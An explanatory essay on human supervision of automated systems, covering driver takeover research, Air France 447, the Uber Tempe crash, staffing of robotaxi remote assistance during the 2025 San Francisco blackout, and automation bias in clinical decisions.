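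In tests by the German inspection company DEKRA, drivers had their hands on the wheel after an average of 5.1 seconds, but four made no attempt to take control, according to DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, looked at what happens after the driver acts. They used real-road recordings of cars that the driver must supervise constantly and can take over without being asked. From 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, they kept 6,206 in which the driver was only staying in lane or following another car. In about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second.

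Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. They estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

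The drivers may still have braked well enough, because the time to collision can keep falling even when the braking is hard enough to prevent a crash. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the time to collision rises only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. Avoiding a collision takes only half that. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, steady braking at anything above 1.7 m/s² prevents a crash, but the time to collision falls at first unless the braking exceeds 3.3 m/s². The recordings do show that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken control, so a study that stops measuring at the driver's first input misses that peak.

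### Situation awareness

A person taking over control spends much of the time working out what is happening. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At roadworks, a driver has to see the sign, realise that her lane is about to close, and anticipate that the lorry beside her will not make room. Eye-tracking in the Department for Transport trials showed that after a takeover request, drivers looked mostly at the road ahead and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors. Many of them could therefore have been steering without knowing about a vehicle beside them.

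Monitoring automation weakens situation awareness. The psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) explains in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* that people look less often at a process that reliable automation is handling, and so perceive less of it. They also understand less of it, because people remember an action better if they chose it themselves (the generation effect), and someone who is monitoring chooses very little. Many automated systems add to the problem by not displaying what they are doing or why.

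### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If monitoring erodes awareness, operators should perform worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages of the work, for example by choosing an action as well as diagnosing a fault, or if it does more within a stage.

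One of the 18 experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some diagnosed and repaired faults by hand. Others had an aid that gave a diagnosis, an aid that also listed the necessary actions, or an aid that carried out those actions once the student agreed. All three aids improved performance while they were functioning. When students had to go back to working by hand, only those who had used the most automated aid had problems.

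Because few of the experiments reported comparable effect sizes, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each one and calculated how well the ranking by degree of automation matched the ranking by performance. A score of +1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for manual performance after the automation failed, across nine. The score for situation awareness was −0.29. Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The scores measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how much worse people performed.

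The analysis also suggested a boundary between aids for understanding a situation and aids for choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the score for performance after failure was −0.90. This is limited evidence, because only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the evidence came mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Of these, one found better routine performance with more automation, two found no difference and one found worse performance. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

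Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness rose, and they handled failures no worse.

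Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the study tested a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve stuck open while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance. Its awareness test measured whether crews knew which plant readings mattered, but a crew in trouble needs to know the current values of those readings. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. Finally, the crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

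The lumberjack effect is a reasonable hypothesis for control rooms, but nobody has properly tested it there. Wickens and colleagues are right that the simulator study cannot refute a claim about failing automation. However, their meta-analysis includes only one experiment relevant to professionals, and it found no effect, so the claim remains unproven for them. The simulator study is still encouraging for designers, since it suggests that automating a procedure need not leave a trained crew less aware of the plant.

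An experiment in Wickens's 2021 talk comes closer to a test. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a computer that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of good advice, the computer recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Far fewer people kept the aircraft safely apart on that first failure than when the advice was correct. People with relevant experience therefore performed worse when the automation failed, but the experiment does not show that this drop in performance grows with automation, because it did not include the failure of a less automated aid.

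### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, one copilot immediately said "I have the controls". Eleven seconds later, the other noted that they had lost the speed readings.

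The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Then the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot kept raising it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aeroplane was already falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

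At around that moment the recorded speeds became invalid, so the warning stopped even though the stall had become worse. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The crew noticed the disconnection at once and had far longer to respond than any driver in the takeover experiments, but they failed at the second step, understanding. BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a presentation of the final report, lists among the causes that the crew never linked the loss of airspeed readings to the procedure for it. All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season.

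Pilots who seem to have lost a skill may never have had it, so the accident cannot show that autopilots erode flying skill, though people often cite it as proof. The only stall exercise that BEA lists for the copilot in the left seat was in 1998, during his training on a smaller Airbus, the A320.

### The Tempe crash

Nine years later, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. The US transport accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system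 recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard at that point and relied on the operator instead.

According to *Blind Spot*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, the system alerted the operator about a second later. By then, the car was roughly 4 metres from the woman. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her response of about a second was quicker than the average in most takeover experiments, but it did not prevent the collision.

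The Tempe crash is therefore evidence about monitoring, and it reveals little about how people respond to a takeover request, because the operator received no useful request. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. One crash is not enough to determine how much the automation, working alone and the operator's own conduct each contributed to her inattention.

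Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because there was no trial, no court considered how well anyone could have monitored such a car night after night.

### Skill loss

An operator can lose track of the situation within minutes, while losing a skill takes months or years. Even experienced operators can get little practice. Long-haul pilots, for example, can spend most of their logged hours monitoring. According to BEA, the copilot who was flying in the Air France accident had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 16 landings and 18 take-offs.

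The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

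A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the design cannot establish that the doctors lost skill. The study compares two periods and has no control group of centres without AI, so the patients or the workload could have changed. Something else does seem to have changed, because doctors who used the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. About half of the later colonoscopies were also unaided, so the doctors were still getting regular practice. If the AI did cause the fall, they may have searched less carefully once they were used to having help, without losing skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors or centres to use AI could separate these explanations.

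### What can be done

Bainbridge's advice that operators should regularly control the plant by hand is sensible, but there is little evidence for how much practice they need. Manual practice maintains the skills of ordinary operation, but operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal. For example, an hour of hand-flying in calm air would not have taught the Air France crew to recognise a stall at 38,000 feet.

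Simulator drills can cover rare conditions. The Air France pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings, yet they did not recognise the situation when it occurred. This suggests that drills should require trainees to work out what has failed. Drills should also include failures of the automation itself. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were more likely to accept an automated aid's diagnosis without checking it if they had never seen the aid fail.

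The evidence for better displays is more direct. In the air traffic experiment, half the participants had an extra screen with a side view of the aircraft, which showed any conflict that the recommended climb or descent would cause. They coped much better with the first failure than the other participants did, and their routine performance was slightly better. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch" because the display made failure less damaging while keeping the benefits of automation. However, the designers knew what kind of failure the experiment would contain and built the display to show it, which is easier than designing a display for unknown failures.

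Earlier warnings help when the system can predict that it will need a person. Liang and colleagues subtracted the drivers' takeover times from the 5 to 15 second time budgets that past studies recommended. This left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They propose that cars should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, although the prediction would have to be reliable for slow drivers in particular. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. If the route is set in advance, the car can warn the driver in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* evaluates such requests for motorway exits. None of these measures would have helped in Tempe, where the software did not detect that it needed a person to take over.

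The most dependable remedy is to make a rapid takeover unnecessary. A car that can reach a minimal risk condition on its own can ask for help without depending on a response. Automation can also keep assisting after a person intervenes. Wang and Zhou argue that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking builds up.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. After the crash, it made both available again, and the NTSB said this added a layer of safety. According to Fortune, Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. At 45 mph, a car covers about 80 metres in that time, which is enough distance to stop without the operator's help.

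## How many machines one operator can support

The operator in Uber's test car had only one vehicle to watch. If a car can stop safely and wait for advice, nobody has to sit in it, and one person can help many cars in turn. Robotaxi companies rely on this arrangement, which they call remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice without driving it. This saves a lot of labour as long as the cars need help at different times.

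### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to gauge how much of a person's attention a robot demands. In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested an equation for it with simulated search robots. In its common form, the estimate is

fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time spent helping it) + 1.

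Suppose a vehicle runs for two hours (7,200 seconds) before it needs help, and each answer takes the operator 30 seconds. The estimate is 7,200/30 + 1 = 241 vehicles, because after helping the first vehicle, she has time to help 240 others before the first needs her again.

One operator can support far fewer vehicles when she drives them remotely, because each one occupies her for as long as it is moving. In one scenario in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 125 remote drivers replace 250 truck drivers, or one for every two trucks.

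Operators tend to manage fewer machines than the estimate suggests. Olsen and Wood first measured unattended time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high, because people gave robots short, easy goals and redirected them before they got into trouble. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) proposes a new model based on this gap. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the operator's estimate of that ability determines how close she gets to it. In the paper's tests, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. The operator's trust in the machine matters less in remote assistance, where the vehicle's software triggers requests for help.

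The time an operator spends helping each machine can also grow with the fleet. Olsen and Wood divide this time into choosing which machine needs attention, understanding its situation, deciding what to do and giving the command. Software can choose which vehicle a remote assistant helps next, but she still has to make sense of a street she may never have seen.

The estimate also assumes that no two vehicles ever need help at the same moment.

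### Random requests

If each vehicle in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 asks for help once every two hours, operators receive 8.3 requests a minute. If each answer takes half a minute, an average of 4.17 operators are busy. At a fan-out of 241 vehicles per operator, five operators would seem to be enough, since 1,000/241 is 4.1. But requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and then some vehicles have to wait.

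Call centres work out the effect with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. If *A* is the average number of busy operators and *N* the number on duty, the share of requests that wait is

*P* = *X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*).

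With eight operators, *X* is 2.25 × 2.09 = 4.70 and the other terms add up to 60.5, so *P* = 4.70/65.2, or about 7%. The mean delay across all requests is *P* times the length of an answer, divided by the average number of spare operators:

0.072 × 30/(8 − 4.17) = 0.56 seconds.

With five operators, 62% of requests would wait and the mean delay would be 22 seconds. Three more operators would remove nearly all the waiting.

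Larger fleets need proportionately fewer operators because random peaks partly cancel out. A fleet of 2,000 vehicles would need 14 operators, not 16, to keep the share that waits at about 5%. The eight operators in the example are busy just over half the time. This may help them, since Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that people who supervise robots may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

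### When every vehicle has the same problem

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut, makes every vehicle ask for help after five minutes of running. Eight operators can answer 16 requests a minute. Once a queue has formed they are always busy, so each vehicle gets one answer every 1,000/16 = 62.5 minutes. It runs for five of those minutes and receives help for half a minute, which leaves a wait of

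62.5 − 5 − 0.5 = 57 minutes.

If all the vehicles first request help at the same moment, they wait an average of about 31 minutes in that round and 57 minutes in later rounds. By then, about 80 vehicles are moving at any time, eight are getting help and 912 are stopped, waiting for it.

| Operators | Requests that wait, random demand | Mean wait, random demand | Mean wait, shared problem |
|---|---|---|---|
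| 5 | 62% | 22 seconds | 95 minutes |
| 8 | 7% | 0.6 seconds | 57 minutes |
| 16 | Almost none | Almost zero | 26 minutes |
| 32 | Almost none | Almost zero | 10 minutes |

The operators work as fast as before and the fleet is the same size, but the requests are now correlated, so a vehicle is likely to need help when all the others do. The eight operators could easily handle ten vehicles that needed help this often because of unrelated faults. They would start to fall behind at about 44 such vehicles, less than 5% of the fleet.

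Average demand barely reflects a short surge in requests. For vehicles that ran all year, one six-hour blackout would add less than 2% to annual requests. During the blackout, however, fan-out would drop from 241 vehicles per operator to 300/30 + 1 = 11, so eight operators could support only 88 vehicles.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when requests come in batches. In their main example, each vehicle's request creates a batch because many operators judge different simulations of what might happen next. They note that disasters also produce batches. They calculated that Los Angeles, with about twice the annual driving of Minneapolis, would need only 1.8 times the staff, whereas doubling the size of each batch exactly doubles the staff required. A planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will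 always hire too few people.

Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road at any moment in Boston alone. If a citywide lockdown left all of them needing a remote driver, the entire national workforce could not serve them.

### The San Francisco blackout

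The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was one such shared problem. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some held up traffic while they waited for a remote agent to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had been effective in smaller outages.

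Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis in the state. Some signals were out by noon, but the vehicles had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the agents fell behind. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its vehicles or return them to the depot.

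Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The company had initially declined to give the number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference with the commission on 9 January, Waymo's representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which stalled vehicles obstructed emergency crews.

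According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles.

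City officials also objected to Waymo's communications. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the emergency management department said that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor reached a Waymo executive almost immediately, but ambulance crews can't use that route. Emergency workers moved some of the vehicles themselves. Waymo apologised for its poor communication. Its staff said they had not suspended the service sooner because they wanted riders to finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

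Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The filing supports his view. The vehicles had been crossing dark signals all afternoon and began to hold up traffic only when the agents could not keep up. Between the first dark signals and the surge, Waymo had five hours to call in staff or take some vehicles off the road.

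Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse than the shortage of agents alone would explain. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have had to free one vehicle before another could move. A system that treats each request separately would not allow for this. Smith wrote before Waymo published its account.

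Waymo has since set up a system that alerts its staff to sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also created a triage system and given its hotline dispatchers more training. It would not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity.

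### What companies disclose

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes to handle. At the rates in the invented example, a fleet of 3,000 would keep 12 or 13 agents busy on an ordinary day, so 70 would be ample. But if 829 vehicles were running together and each requested help after five minutes, answering them promptly would occupy about 75 agents, more than Waymo has on duty worldwide.

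*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven US companies, found that none would disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. The truck developer Aurora said only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), and Waymo called its figures a trade secret.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that agents answer in seconds, on average, and that the vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent replies. This lets 70 agents support more vehicles on an ordinary day. But during the blackout, vehicles made more requests, and those that asked for confirmation at a dark signal waited for the reply, which removed much of this advantage.

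The Markey report also criticises the agents' qualifications. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they support and leaves collisions and other complex events to staff in the United States. The report argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US test. The concern is reasonable, but the report has no comparison of error rates to support it. In its main example, an agent's bad advice led a Waymo vehicle to pass a stopped school bus illegally, but the report does not establish whether that agent had a US licence.

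Average one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent, also varied, from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no federal standard or research that sets a limit for remote assistance.

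For a stationary vehicle, a quarter-second delay matters far less than several minutes in a queue. The short delay matters more if the scene changes while the agent is deciding, although the companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Regulators would learn more from the total time between request and answer, particularly in the busiest hour of the year. The average over all requests could easily be a few seconds despite long waits on an evening like 20 December.

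### New rules in the United States

On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and asked the developers to meet with it by the end of the month and bring solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo, which had driverless operations in 11 US cities, as the letter's main target.

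More agents would solve only part of this problem, because a vehicle that does not recognise a fire scene may never send a request for help.

California has gone further. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of its requirements become operative on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) summarises them. Since July 2026, state rules have already required companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official request. The new law keeps these rules and adds several others:

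- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.
- They must send local technicians, who can move or tow a vehicle, as soon as they learn that one is obstructing traffic or emergency access.
- During a fleetwide failure, they must immediately tell local authorities where their vehicles are and what condition they are in.
- If a vehicle blocks first responders in an emergency for more than 30 minutes, the company may face a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle.

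Earlier versions of the bill set a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the original ratio, one person for every three vehicles, did not account for how often vehicles request help. The Assembly Transportation Committee analysed a later version that set the ratio at one person for every five vehicles. Legal 500's summary of the signed law mentions no ratio.

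The objection is sound for ordinary days, when a one-to-five rule would give the invented fleet 200 operators and about four would be busy. During a blackout, though, the fleet would need more than eight operators, and 200 would be enough. The rule on simultaneous sessions is more relevant because it concerns peak demand. But as Legal 500 describes it, that rule covers communications capacity, so a company could have plenty of bandwidth and still have too few operators.

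### Preparing for a shared problem

A company can bring in extra staff when demand surges, as one San Francisco supervisor urged Waymo to do, but it might need many. In the table's hypothetical fleet, doubling the operators from eight to 16 still leaves a mean wait of 26 minutes, and removing the queue would take at least 91 operators. Extra staff also need training in advance. Waymo lets agents answer only the types of request they are certified for and makes them requalify every six months. A reserve of trained employees who normally do other jobs is therefore more realistic than emergency hiring.

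Parking half the vehicles shortens the queue by as much as doubling the staff. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, reduces the number of vehicles available, calls in more agents or moves work to another centre. UK air traffic controllers similarly restricted flights after their flight plan system failed. However, a robotaxi may have to cross several unlit traffic signals to reach a parking place, so the company has to start parking vehicles before the queue builds up.

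Triage shortens the wait for urgent requests but lengthens it for the rest. If one of the eight operators handled only urgent requests, such as a vehicle blocking an ambulance, the mean wait for other requests would rise from 57 to about 66 minutes. That increase is worth accepting to answer urgent requests promptly, as long as fewer than two arrive per minute. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in vehicle requests had also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline, which suggests that the hotline should have dedicated staff too.

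Hundreds of vehicles were sending Waymo's agents much the same request, and the most efficient remedy is for one person to mark the blackout on a map, which can resolve many of those requests at once. But the map has to eliminate nearly all the requests. If each vehicle in the hypothetical fleet sent a request after 50 minutes of running instead of five, a 90% reduction, the mean wait would still be about 12 minutes. At 100 minutes, it would be under two seconds. A mistake on the map would also affect the whole fleet. A blackout zone drawn too widely could include intersections where the signals still work, so the vehicles should continue to check each signal.

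All these measures can fail, so a vehicle's behaviour while it waits matters as much as the length of the wait. Hans and Walter (2025) point out in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that remote assistance generally starts with the vehicle stopping, which can itself disrupt traffic. According to Aurora's letter, its trucks perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. SAE level 4 covers vehicles that need no human fallback within their operational design domain. Smith says that a vehicle that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as level 4.

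At a dark signal, a vehicle could request confirmation from a remote agent before it reaches the intersection, pull over if no answer comes, or proceed as at a four-way stop after a set time. Proceeding would do the most to prevent a jam, but it is safe only if the confirmation was unnecessary. Waymo has not published how often its agents answered "no". If they almost never did, the checks added little safety and could have ended long before the blackout, but if refusals were common, vehicles that proceed without confirmation will make some of the mistakes the agents used to catch.

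Companies can also rehearse for emergencies. In October 2025, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. A useful drill would have every vehicle in a city send a help request within the same few minutes and measure how long operators take to answer the last one.

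## Checking a machine's decision before it takes effect

A remote agent who confirms that a robotaxi may cross an intersection where the traffic lights are out is checking a decision before it takes effect. Whether her answer makes the crossing safer depends on what she can see, how long she has to look and whether she can say no.

### Approval and validation

A person can approve a machine's decision just by letting it go ahead, but validating it also requires testing it against something independent of the machine. The log may look the same in both cases, because it often records the click but not the reasoning behind it.

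A pharmacist who checks the doses that hospital software recommends needs independent evidence, such as the patient's weight and kidney results from the original records rather than the software's summary. She needs time to read them and enough knowledge of the drug to spot a wrong dose. She also needs to be able to refuse a dose without the ward giving it anyway or her manager counting the refusal against her.

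*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a list by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct and the intention to do the job properly. The last two are easy to forget when an organisation staffs a check. A validator with good evidence and plenty of time will still miss errors if she is exhausted or sees no point in the work.

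Workshops run by Faas and her co-authors show how people check a machine's decisions when they are short of time. Psychologists and computer scientists checked the grades that an AI system had given to student tests. They had the students' answers and a sample solution, but only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where the AI was weak. The workshops recorded how participants experienced these approaches, so they don't show which one catches the most wrong grades.

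### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an unoccupied Waymo vehicle was driving east through Austin, Texas, when an oncoming school bus stopped to pick up students. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for it. The vehicle then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

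The vehicle had stopped correctly, and a person's answer set it moving again. Nobody can yet tell whether the agent failed to validate the decision properly or was never in a position to do so. The preliminary account does not cover what images the agent saw, whether the lights and stop arms were visible in them, how long the agent had to answer, or whether "I can't tell" was a possible reply. If the picture was clear, the agent misjudged good evidence, but if it was blurred and the only buttons were "yes" and "no", much of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

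Some press reports went further than the investigators. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) states a conclusion the NTSB had not reached, as the agency is still working on the probable cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that passing cars prompted the vehicle to send its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events: three cars passed the bus after the Waymo vehicle stopped, and another passed before the agent replied. If the agent saw this traffic, they may have taken it as a sign that the bus's signals were off, but that is a guess.

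The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the incident isn't evidence against Waymo's use of agents abroad, but it does raise doubts about how the check works. A wrong "no" could kill a child, whereas waiting for a school bus takes only a little time, so it would be reasonable to require more evidence for moving than for staying put, such as confirmation from a second agent. Robotaxi companies say that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but this one acted on it.

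Waymo had already had to correct its software's behaviour at school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that some vehicles stopped for a bus and then set off again because the software had concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is also unclear how many of those involved a remote agent. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

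### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias works by cutting a search short. A radiologist reading a breast scan unaided might compare both breasts, look at last year's images and return to an area that bothered her. If software has already given an answer, she can stop sooner. This is sensible when the software is nearly always right, but when it is wrong, she may accept a false finding or miss a cancer because the software marked nothing.

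Anchoring pulls a person's judgement towards the first answer she sees, even if she doesn't trust the machine that gave it. A radiologist who reads "probably benign" before she sees the scan may look for signs that fit, and then adjust too little when she finds signs that don't.

Wrong advice from a person can do similar damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a response to advice in general, and telling staff to distrust computers would not remove that part.

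People defer to an algorithm more as its answer becomes harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

Neither mechanism obviously explains the "No" in Austin. The vehicle's question, at least as the NTSB quotes it, was neutral and included no suggested answer for the agent to accept.

### What wrong advice does to experts

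*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The supposed AI suggested the right category for the first 10, which built up its credibility, and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

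In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1.

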